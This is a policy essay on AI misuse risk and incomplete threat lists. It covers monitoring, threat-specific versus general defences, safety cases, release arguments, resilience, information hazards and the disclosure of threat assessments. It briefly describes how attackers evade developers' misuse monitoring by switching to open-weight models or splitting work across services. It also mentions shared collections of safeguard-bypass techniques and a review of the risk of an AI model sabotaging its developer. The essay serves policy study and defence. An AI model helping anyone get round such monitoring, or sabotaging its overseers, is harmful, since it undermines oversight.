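Open-weight models create the largest gap in monitoring, because developers receive no record of what people do with a model after downloading it. If Casper is right about the six-month lag, monitoring a closed model gives its developer about six months to learn how people try to misuse a new ability before open-weight models have it too. Developers could use that time to warn governments and add to their threat lists. But better monitoring of closed models may also push careful attackers toward open ones, so a fall in suspicious conversations could mean that there are fewer attackers or that the developer can no longer see them.

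When someone spreads a project over several services, each company may see a few harmless-looking conversations, and only a person who saw them all would be suspicious. Companies could share more information about users, but this would reduce the privacy of the many innocent people who also use several services. Companies are also more likely to share details of accounts that already look dangerous, which doesn't help when no single company has grounds for suspicion.

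Some attacks leave no trace beforehand. A developer can learn about a new kind of fraud from its first victims and protect others, so a delay of a few weeks is tolerable. With mass-casualty misuse, the first sign of a new method may be the attack itself. Monitoring helps only if the preparation takes long enough, leaves a record and looks unusual to somebody. Preparation may not meet these conditions if the attackers need little help from AI or ask only ordinary questions, and the developer will then not learn of the method until it has been used.

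## Choosing defences and release conditions when the list is incomplete

If the first sign of a new attack method may be the attack itself, some defences have to be in place before anyone knows about the method. A threat-specific defence, such as a vaccine against one disease, works against one listed method. A threat-agnostic defence, such as clean indoor air, works against many methods, including some that nobody has listed. Governments have to divide their money between the two. Developers similarly have to decide whether to release a model when nobody can describe every way people might misuse it.

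### Defences against one threat and defences against many

US laboratories must register before they work with any pathogen or toxin on an official list, which the government reviews at least every two years. A list of names is easy to follow and enforce because an item is either on it or not. However, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), list-based screening has missed items outside its list, and AI-assisted design makes this weakness more serious.

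Regulators can instead control things by their effects. Britain tried this with recreational drugs after manufacturers kept selling new substances that no law named. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of almost anything with a psychoactive effect, including drugs not yet invented. A year later, prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in a dispute about whether the Act covered it. Controlling pathogens by their effects is harder still, because somebody has to predict what an unfamiliar organism would do. A US policy of May 2024 combined the two approaches, covering research according to the pathogen involved and the result that scientists could reasonably expect. The White House ordered a revision a year later.

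Detection methods divide in the same way. Most medical tests detect one disease, while pathogen-agnostic detection reads all the genetic material in a sample from patients or wastewater and looks for anything unfamiliar. Laboratories used this approach to identify the virus that causes COVID-19 in patients who had tested negative for known diseases. It costs more than a test for one disease, and specialists have to interpret far more data.

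Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record time. During those months people relied on general measures such as ventilation, air filters and masks. A hospital that had stockpiled good respirators in 2019 could use them at once, even though nobody had known which disease was coming. Once available, the vaccines prevented most severe illness, which few general measures can match.

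A general measure can work even when its builders misunderstand the threat. In the 1860s London built new sewers largely because officials believed foul smells caused disease. They were wrong about cholera, but the sewers kept waste out of the drinking water and the epidemics stopped.

Emergency managers call their version of this approach all-hazards planning. Floods, explosions and epidemics have different causes, but after any of them someone has to warn the public, shelter people, treat the injured and keep the authorities in contact with each other. American planners therefore write the main part of a plan around these functions and add shorter sections for hazards with special needs. After September 11, the Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were deliberate attacks, and used them to derive 37 capabilities, such as mass care. The scenarios did not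 cover every possible disaster, and did not need to, as long as the capabilities included what an unlisted disaster would also require.

| Task | Threat-specific | Threat-agnostic | What the agnostic version still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access | List of named agents | Rule about what an item does | Somebody can tell what it does |
| Detection | Test for one disease | Reading all genetic material in a sample | The threat is biological |
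| Protection | Vaccine | Clean air, respirators | The threat travels through the air |
| Emergency planning | Plan for one hazard | All-hazards plan | The disaster creates familiar needs |

The last column shows that "threat-agnostic" is a matter of degree. Clean air protects against many diseases but does nothing about a cyberattack.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same (all the figures in this example are invented). A specific measure removes 80% of the risk from threat A. Threat A makes up 62.5% of the listed risk, so the measure removes half of the listed risk (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A general measure removes 30% of all risk, listed or not. If u is the unlisted remainder's share of the total, the specific measure removes 0.5 × (1 − u) of the total, and the two are equally good when

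0.5 × (1 − u) = 0.3

which gives u = 0.4. The specific measure is better while the unlisted remainder is below 40% of the total, and the general measure is better above that.

| Unlisted share of total risk | Removed by the specific measure | Removed by the general measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |

The government only needs to know whether u, the unlisted share, exceeds 40%. The engineers' guidelines for accidents put it at half or more for every new system, which would favour the general measure, but nobody knows whether those figures apply to misuse.

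This result depends on the assumption that the general measure works equally well on unlisted threats. Its designers probably tested it on threats they knew about, and attackers may prefer methods that it does not affect. If the measure removes 30% of the listed risk but only a share g of the unlisted risk, the break-even point becomes

u = 0.2 / (0.2 + g)

This gives 40% for g = 0.3 (as before), 67% for g = 0.1, and 80% for g = 0.05. If g is zero, the specific measure is always at least as good.

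Before the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear regulators similarly assumed that a plant able to cope with a few extreme accidents could cope with any real one. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) explain in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* that this assumption was harder to apply than it seemed, because an accident can be severe in several respects and no single extreme case covers all the others. A government that prepares for the largest epidemic it can imagine may likewise be unprepared for a smaller emergency of another kind.

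Earlier purchases also affect which measure is best to buy next. Suppose the government already has the measure against A and can now buy either the general measure or one that removes 80% of the risk from B, the only other threat on the list. The general measure is now the better choice if unlisted threats made up more than a third of the original risk, whereas before they had to make up more than 40%. A government that always buys protection against the largest remaining listed threat may therefore keep doing so after the general measure has become the better choice.

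### Choosing without trusted probabilities

So far the government has needed at least a rough idea of u. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who have no probabilities they trust, and Youngblood and colleagues review them for nuclear plants that face cyberattacks. Savage's rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known the future:

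regret = result of the best option in that future − result of the chosen option

The government then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the next table, the listed risk is 10 expected deaths a year and the unlisted risk is unknown (all figures are invented).

| Unlisted deaths a year | Total with neither measure | Total with the specific measure | Total with the general measure | Regret: specific | Regret: general |
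|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 7 | 0 |

The largest regret is 7 deaths for the specific measure and 2 for the general one, so minimax regret favours the general measure. Two other rules also favour it in this case. Wald's rule compares worst cases, which are 28 deaths for the general measure and 35 for the specific one. Laplace's rule treats the three futures as equally likely and compares average deaths, which are 16.3 for the general measure and 18.3 for the specific one.

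With minimax regret, assessors can account for unlisted methods without describing them. The last row assumes only that these methods might kill 30 people a year. But the assessors have to decide that 30 is the highest figure worth considering. If they stop at 10, the largest regret is 1 for the specific measure and 2 for the general one, and the recommendation reverses. The rule doesn't need probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which futures the assessors include, so an incomplete list is still a problem.

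Changing the unit of measurement can also reverse the recommendation. If officials measure success by the percentage of risk removed, the specific measure removes 50%, 25% and 12.5% in the three futures, and the general measure removes 30% in each. The largest regret is 17.5 percentage points for the specific measure and 20 for the general one, so the rule favours the specific measure. Deaths are the more sensible unit here, but a government that reports percentages could easily apply the rule to percentages instead.

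Minimax regret also ignores any evidence about how likely each future is. If the assessors were 90% sure that the unlisted risk was zero, the specific measure would save more lives on average, even if they assigned the remaining 10% to the worst future. Adding a third option can also change the ranking of the first two, because regret is measured against the best option available in each future.

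Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, uses the futures differently. Analysts start with a proposed plan, run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the plan and repeat. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. In the example above, they would report that the specific measure becomes the worse choice once unlisted methods kill more than about 7 people a year. Officials who disagree about probabilities can at least argue about that number. But the computer model contains only the mechanisms its builders put into it. If every simulated attack passes through a safeguard, the plan will look robust however many assumptions the analysts vary.

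Youngblood and colleagues favour assessing an attack's difficulty instead of its likelihood, and protecting the components that many attack scenarios share. Protecting these components could also make some unlisted attacks harder, if they depend on the same components. But Youngblood and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a working measure of difficulty.

### Release arguments that do not need a complete list

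A developer can argue that a model is safe to release even if the list of attack methods is incomplete. The simplest argument is one from inability, which claims that every serious attack requires some general ability and that the model can't provide it. If both claims are true, the argument holds whichever methods are missing from the list.

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), shows how a developer might make this argument for cyberattacks. The developer tests the model on the least demanding scenarios that could cause serious harm. If the model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which revises an earlier safety case for a different risk, raises the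 possibility that an AI might use strategies with no human equivalent, so that comparisons with human ability would understate the danger. The reasoning has a further gap for misuse, because attackers need different kinds of help. A model without the expertise to design an attack may still help someone with that expertise plan one.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and have to replace them as models improved. This has largely happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and so can't argue that it lacks dangerous abilities. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with non-novel weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not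 rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A narrower inability argument still holds. Anthropic judges that its models have not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at proposing new scenarios in OpenAI's pilot exercise. This matters for unlisted methods because a model that can't invent them won't suggest them. But the argument doesn't cover a person who already has an idea for a new method and wants help carrying it out.

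Developers can also argue that a model's marginal risk is low because it adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere. If a new model is no better at anything than an available one, costs at least as much and is at least as well guarded, it adds nothing to any attack method, including methods nobody has thought of. But the comparison has to cover every relevant ability, because a model that matches its rivals on ten listed tests may still be better at something that only method D requires.

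Several publications have tried to define the comparison more carefully. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) asks analysts to consider existing defences and how they will change in response to the new risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the comparison, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

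The choice of baseline has since become more important. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited early studies in which people with chatbots from 2023 were no better at finding information about biological weapons than people with only the internet. At that time, a developer could argue that its model added little risk compared with a world without AI. Now that developers can't rule out that their models provide substantial help, they may prefer to compare a new model with other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which of these baselines they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

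The marginal argument is least useful for the most capable model, which by definition has no equal to compare it with. It also has limits for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a release adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and available. But users can train the model further after release, so the framework asks developers to test again after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the company's previous one. A mistaken release is permanent because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

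Finally, a developer can limit a powerful model to vetted users. Vetting screens people instead of methods, so it applies equally to methods nobody has listed. It also lets developers relax some refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6. How well it works depends on who applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people in a population of one million want to cause mass casualties. A developer admits 20,000 people, and its checks stop nine out of ten malicious applicants. If malicious people are no more likely to apply than anyone else, the expected number who get in is 0.02. If all ten apply because the restricted model is more helpful, the expected number rises to 1, 50 times as many.

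Vetting is also weakest against people with real credentials. The users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were scientists, the kind of people a biology vetting scheme would probably admit. If open models catch up within months, limiting access only delays the danger.

### Recording the claim that nothing important is missing

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. The template by Goemans and colleagues divides a broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower ones until tests or other evidence can support each of them. At each division the developer also has to claim that the narrower claims together cover the broad one, so readers can see where the argument depends on a complete list. The template also records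 the main doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| Claim in the template | Suggested support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified all major areas of risk, and their combined risk is acceptable | Assessments by governments and other outsiders; structured hazard analysis | Nobody can check for areas that everyone has missed |
| Conventional and novel attacks together include every cyberattack | None, because it is true by definition | It gives no information about the novel attacks |
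| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may come too fast, and the company may resist a shutdown |
| The developer chose the right scenarios for conventional attacks | Work by recognised specialists; outside review | Governments may keep some methods secret |

Goemans and colleagues raise only the doubts in the last two rows of the table. Their category of novel attacks resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other", but they also require the developer to watch for new attacks, update the argument and be able to withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public, so they say it would need more foresight from the start. SaferAI compared twelve frameworks and found that only Meta commits to scanning for novel risks after release.

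Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, though they would like future versions to include probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of the same template. If seven claims must all be true and are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% in each:

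0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Suppose one of the seven claims is that the list includes every significant threat, and reviewers are only 80% confident in it. Overall confidence could not exceed 80%, even if they were certain of the other six. If they were 99.3% confident in each of the other six, it would be about 77%. Better tests of the listed threats can't raise it much, so the developer would have to find support for the claim about the list or make the argument depend less on it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different lines of argument for one claim might help. For example, a developer could combine limited access with a narrow inability argument, provided that no single unlisted method would defeat both.

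Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to be given the explicit task of attacking the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer then has to refute each doubt the outsiders raise, change the system or the argument to remove it, or record it as a remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that would reduce confidence the most, seem likely to be right and take little effort to resolve. The doubt that there may be a threat nobody thought of could easily come last in this order, since nobody knows how to resolve it.

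The 2026 revision mentioned above leaves the doubt about non-human strategies open but relies mainly on controls over the AI, so the outcome no longer depends on that doubt. It even describes a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether. For misuse, a developer could similarly rely less on the claim that its list is complete and more on access limits, monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model.

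Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems with well-understood risks, and a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so a tidy argument may reassure people too much. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof. But a developer that writes no safety case still assumes that its list of attack methods is good enough, and outsiders cannot see which of its decisions depend on that assumption.

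Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires for uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards. In the original example with methods A to D, the assessors counted 8 expected deaths against a limit of 10. They would have refused the release if a safety margin had capped the listed risk at a fifth of the limit, or 2 expected deaths.

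### Adapting society to advanced AI

All these release conditions depend on developers controlling who can use their models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect such control to become harder as more organisations can afford to build powerful models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used by 2024. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to reduce the harm that follows from a given AI ability, whoever has it.

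"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence prevents the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on essential services, its examples include international agreements on prosecution (avoidance), AI that finds and fixes software flaws (defence), and backup power for hospitals (remedy).

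Remedies often depend least on the attack method. A hospital generator works whether the power failed because of a cyberattack, a storm or something nobody has thought of. Avoidance usually requires knowing more about how the attack would work, because somebody has to decide which resource to protect or which act to punish. Governments that distrust their threat lists therefore have a reason to spend more on remedies, even though preventing an attack is better than recovering from one.

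Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, implements it and measures the result. The cycle begins with a threat model, so it can miss threats just as any other list can. They define resilience as the capacity to go through this cycle, and that capacity also helps with threats that weren't on the list. A country with good incident reporting, skilled agencies and money in reserve can respond faster to method D once somebody discovers it. The main obstacles are that organisations may not share an understanding of the risk, institutions may move too slowly and countries may fail to coordinate. It took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood.

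### Whether general resilience is worth the cost

Critics of general resilience mainly object that it costs too much, takes too long to build, and is so hard to measure that nobody can tell whether the money was well spent.

Cleaning the air in every public building costs far more than guarding a few laboratories. Also, because the benefits are spread over everyone, no single company or agency has much reason to pay, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. The UK AI Security Institute's resilience grants came to at most £4 million in total. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge covers a range of causes, only one of which is AI resilience. The report calls known spending on resilience small compared with overall investment in AI.

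General measures recover part of their cost in ordinary years. Cleaner air also reduces colds and influenza, and offline backups help a company after an employee's mistake. If a hypothetical programme costs $100 million a year and saves $70 million in sick leave, its net cost of $30 million is the fair figure to compare with the cost of threat-specific measures. Some general measures, however, have little everyday value. A stockpile of respirators may sit unused until it expires, so its owners have to justify it by rare events alone.

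The objection that general defences take too long is harder to answer. Developers release new models every few months, while governments need years to change buildings, train staff or reorganise supply chains. Threat-specific defences are often quicker to build, but work on them can't start until somebody knows the threat, which is too late for an unlisted method. General work could have started years earlier. A developer should still count only the resilience that already exists, because plans to improve hospitals by 2030 don't reduce the risk from a model released in 2026.

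The evidence on measurement favours the critics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", with little evidence about how well most measures work for AI risks. Some of the available data are opinions. For example, a World Economic Forum survey asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on essential services. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring the capacities and resources that help a society cope. But analysts choose what to measure by first working out how a shock might happen, so the indicators may leave out whatever an unlisted threat would damage.

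Defenders of resilience can reply that ordinary emergencies test it constantly. Officials can measure how quickly a city restores power after a storm, or how many extra patients its hospitals can treat in a bad influenza season. Such tests reveal weaknesses that a plan would not. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work. An attacker, unlike a storm, can choose the weakest point, so a city that copes well with storms may still cope badly with an attack.

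Some general defences could also help attackers. An AI model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for anyone else with access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The risk of helping attackers is much lower for generators, respirators and clean air, which give an attacker nothing useful.

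Governments can use different approaches for different threats. Where they know a method well and it accounts for much of the risk, they usually do better to spend on a specific defence, as in the budget example. The less confident they are in the list, the stronger the case for general measures, especially those that are useful every year. Developers control little of this spending, but they can release models in stages, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend, and use the time to give defenders early access and tell governments which abilities to expect.

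## Whether to publish threat lists

A developer that tells a government which abilities to expect has to write down what people could do with them, and that description would also be useful to attackers. Most measures that improve a threat list have this drawback. A register of rejected ideas or a merged list from several red teams helps defenders more than a few broad categories do, but it would also help an attacker more if it leaked.

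### What attackers could learn from a list

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. The information may be specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. Merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if the idea is already public.

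Threat lists contain few technical details, so the main concern is often that they draw attackers' attention to the most effective methods. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the ones that would work best. A list from experts shortens the search. An accurate ranking of threats is more hazardous than a vague one because an enemy can use it to find the defenders' greatest weaknesses.

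Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in April 1999 that his group had become aware of one class of weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. His message is good evidence that this concern prompted the group's interest, but the group might have had the idea later anyway. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and started its own programme.

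Lewis, Millett and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of an information hazard but add that the hazard depends on who might misuse the information. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy idea themselves, so defenders lose little by discussing it openly. Publishing the same idea is risky if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them would never have thought of it. A dangerous project also tends to require several pieces of information, and the hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish.

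AI can change which piece an attacker is missing. If a model can supply the technical details, the attacker may lack only the idea. An entry that was harmless when published could therefore become dangerous with the next generation of models, and nobody can take it back. Lewis, Millett and colleagues advise considering expected future hazards as well as present ones.

Attackers can also learn what defenders neglect. Developers can use published refusal rates, such as those in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, to see which safeguards to improve, but the same rates can show an attacker which kinds of request usually succeed. Someone who already has method D in mind could notice that it is missing from a developer's list of tests.

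The earlier substitution example shows how publication might increase harm. All numbers here are invented. Safeguards had cut the harm from methods A, B and C to 2 expected deaths per attack, while D would still kill 5. If one attacker in ten considers D, expected deaths average 2.3 per attack. Suppose somebody publishes D, half of attackers now consider it, and developers need three months to build a safeguard that cuts D to 2 as well.

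| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports D | 2.3 | No safeguard, so still 2.3 |
| Somebody publishes D | 3.5 | 2 |
| Somebody tells only the developers | 2.3 | 2 |

Compared with silence, publication adds 1.2 deaths per attack for three months and prevents 0.3 per attack from then on. If attacks come at a steady rate, it takes another year to offset the added deaths. A private warning avoids those deaths, so publication is the better choice only if it leads to a defence that a private warning would not. *Data hazards in synthetic biology*, which describes warning labels for risky data projects, similarly cautions that labels without safeguards could become attention hazards themselves.

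### The case for disclosure

Private warnings fail when their recipients ignore them, and they can't help with a method that nobody in the private group has thought of. Outsiders can't find omissions in a list they can't see. If each outside reader has an independent 10% chance of noticing a missing method, 20 readers have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of them will notice it. A developer's own staff are less independent of one another. If either governments or developers take their categories from the other, they may also repeat the other's blind spots. This is one reason SaferAI wants companies to publish their risk models.

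Secrecy can also keep mistakes about listed threats from being corrected. Lewis, Millett and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which scientists reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But this left fewer groups able to develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the toxin's novelty and its resistance to antitoxins. A developer could likewise spend years guarding against an exaggerated threat because nobody outside the company could test the claim.

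One reason to publicise a danger is that well-meaning people may cause harm if they don't know about it. In 2001 the Australian government judged it safer to publish a worrying result from virus research than to withhold it, largely because another group might unknowingly create the same danger. The scientists who warned about mirror life also wanted to reach colleagues who meant no harm. This reason applies less to deliberate misuse, where some readers intend harm.

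Trying to impose secrecy late can be worse than publishing openly or saying nothing. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended against publishing two influenza papers after one of the scientists had presented his work at a conference. The dispute involved two governments and the World Health Organization, and gave the research far more publicity. Lewis, Millett and colleagues therefore recommend considering such hazards before the work begins. For a threat assessment, this would mean deciding what to publish before anyone knows what the assessors will find.

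### The unilateralist's curse

Even if a developer keeps method D private, testers, academics, government institutes and rival companies may have found it too, and any of them could publish it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that in this situation, whether the method is published depends on whoever is most optimistic about the effects of publishing it.

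In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N holders estimates V with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, let p be the probability that a given holder wrongly judges publication to be beneficial. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one holder publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

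Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake.

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each additional person who sees a threat list might notice an omission, but might also decide to make the list public. The chance that at least one reader does so follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of the 20 readers finds an omission.

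In the model, all the holders want what is best for everyone, and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But it takes only one optimist to publish the information, and the pessimists can't reverse that. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether publishing was a mistake.

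The bias reverses when every holder has a veto. If publication would be beneficial (V = +1) and five organisations must all agree to it, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly objects. A joint report by several developers could easily be too cautious for this reason.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which holders of the information become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision with each other, though they may not know who the other holders are, and whether to share the information may be what is in dispute. A holder can also consider what it would imply if no one else favoured publishing. In a version of the model where publication is as likely to be good as bad, four holders do best if each publishes only when the estimated value is above 1, instead of above zero. Holders can also defer to an institution. Some scientific journals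 agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice, after two studies that some people thought could help weapons developers. A tester who finds method D could refer it to a panel that developers and governments had agreed on beforehand.

Two online replies challenge the idea that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the belief that the curse affects even rational agents. Bostrom and his co-authors partly agree, since sufficiently rational holders in their model avoid the problem even without communicating, but they doubt that real people can do the necessary reasoning. The model exaggerates the danger when holders have similar training, because their errors are then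 not independent.

A good reason to withhold methods of mass killing is that they can be published later, but publication can't be undone. This reason is weaker when a defence would take years to build and nobody will start on it without public pressure.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

Developers and governments already use several arrangements that let some people check a threat assessment without showing it to everyone.

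| Arrangement | Who sees the scenarios | What an outside reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | The developer | Which risks the report covers, the published reasoning, and where text is missing |
| Contractual or classified review | Selected reviewers | The list itself, if the reviewer is one of those selected; otherwise only their published conclusions |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Officials | Very little, unless the officials publish their findings |
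| Sharing among developers | Other developers | The published rules of the scheme |
| Publishing the procedure only | The developer | Who searched, how, and for how long |

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and explains that choice, so readers can object that another risk belongs there. But its contents page marks a whole appendix as redacted, and readers can't tell whether that appendix answers their objection. Under California's SB 53, developers may redact the documents the law requires to protect, for example, public safety or trade secrets. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check what they left out.

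In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a later review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to indicate wherever its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they must take on trust. Neither review concerned misuse, but reviewers could examine an unpublished list of attack methods in the same way, provided the developer asked them to look for missing entries. Anthropic's policy does not specifically call for this.

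Reviewers with security clearance could also compare a developer's list with intelligence about real plots. Goemans and colleagues worry that governments know of attack methods they keep secret, and this comparison would address that worry. The UK and US institutes that test models before release are the obvious candidates to do it, but the public learns little about what they examine. More openness is possible. The National Research Council and the Department of Homeland Security argued in public about how the 2006 bioterrorism assessment calculated risk, and readers could follow the argument without being given instructions for an attack.

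Unlike a reviewer hired by a single company, a regulator can compare companies. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send reports on their models' risks to the European Commission's AI Office and may publish only summaries. If method D appears in one company's report and not in five others, officials with enough expertise to notice the difference could ask the other five about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a body able to receive incident reports may still lack the capacity to act on them. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. That is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow.

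The Forum's March 2025 sharing agreement defines "threats" as attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Information about AI help with CBRN weapons falls under "capabilities of concern", which cover any ability that could cause large-scale harm. Method D could therefore qualify even if it fits no existing category. At the time of the May 2026 brief, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluations and safeguards.

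The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have told each other about security flaws and exchanged safety protocols and collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards. The Forum says this has made their models safer, but it gives no figures. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

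Sharing can also make the members' lists more alike. If six companies write their lists separately and then compare them, they learn what each missed and can use the overlap to estimate how many methods they all missed. If they start from a shared list, they lose that information and may all overlook the same method.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, also proposes rules for what to publish about biological safety tests. The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds and limitations would normally be public. Detailed threat models would go only to trusted experts, governments and other developers, and those for the gravest threats would stay mostly private. Specific weaknesses in a model would also stay mostly private, at least until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, passes.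 OpenAI's account of its exercise with two pandemic experts roughly follows this pattern.

Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the results should reveal less that is dangerous. That is reasonable for the model's answers, but the experts' prompts may still contain ideas that are unsafe to publish. If developers publish details only after reassuring results, an attacker could also treat a redaction as a sign that the testers had found something. Applying the same redactions whatever the result would avoid this, but would also hide some harmless details.

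These public descriptions of procedures don't let readers judge whether the list is any good. An independent reviewer could compare the developer's list with one that outside experts had written separately. Suppose the experts list 12 methods and the developer has 9 of them. The reviewer would tell the developer privately about the other three and publish only the counts. Readers could then see that the developer had missed a quarter of the experts' methods, without any of the methods being revealed to attackers.
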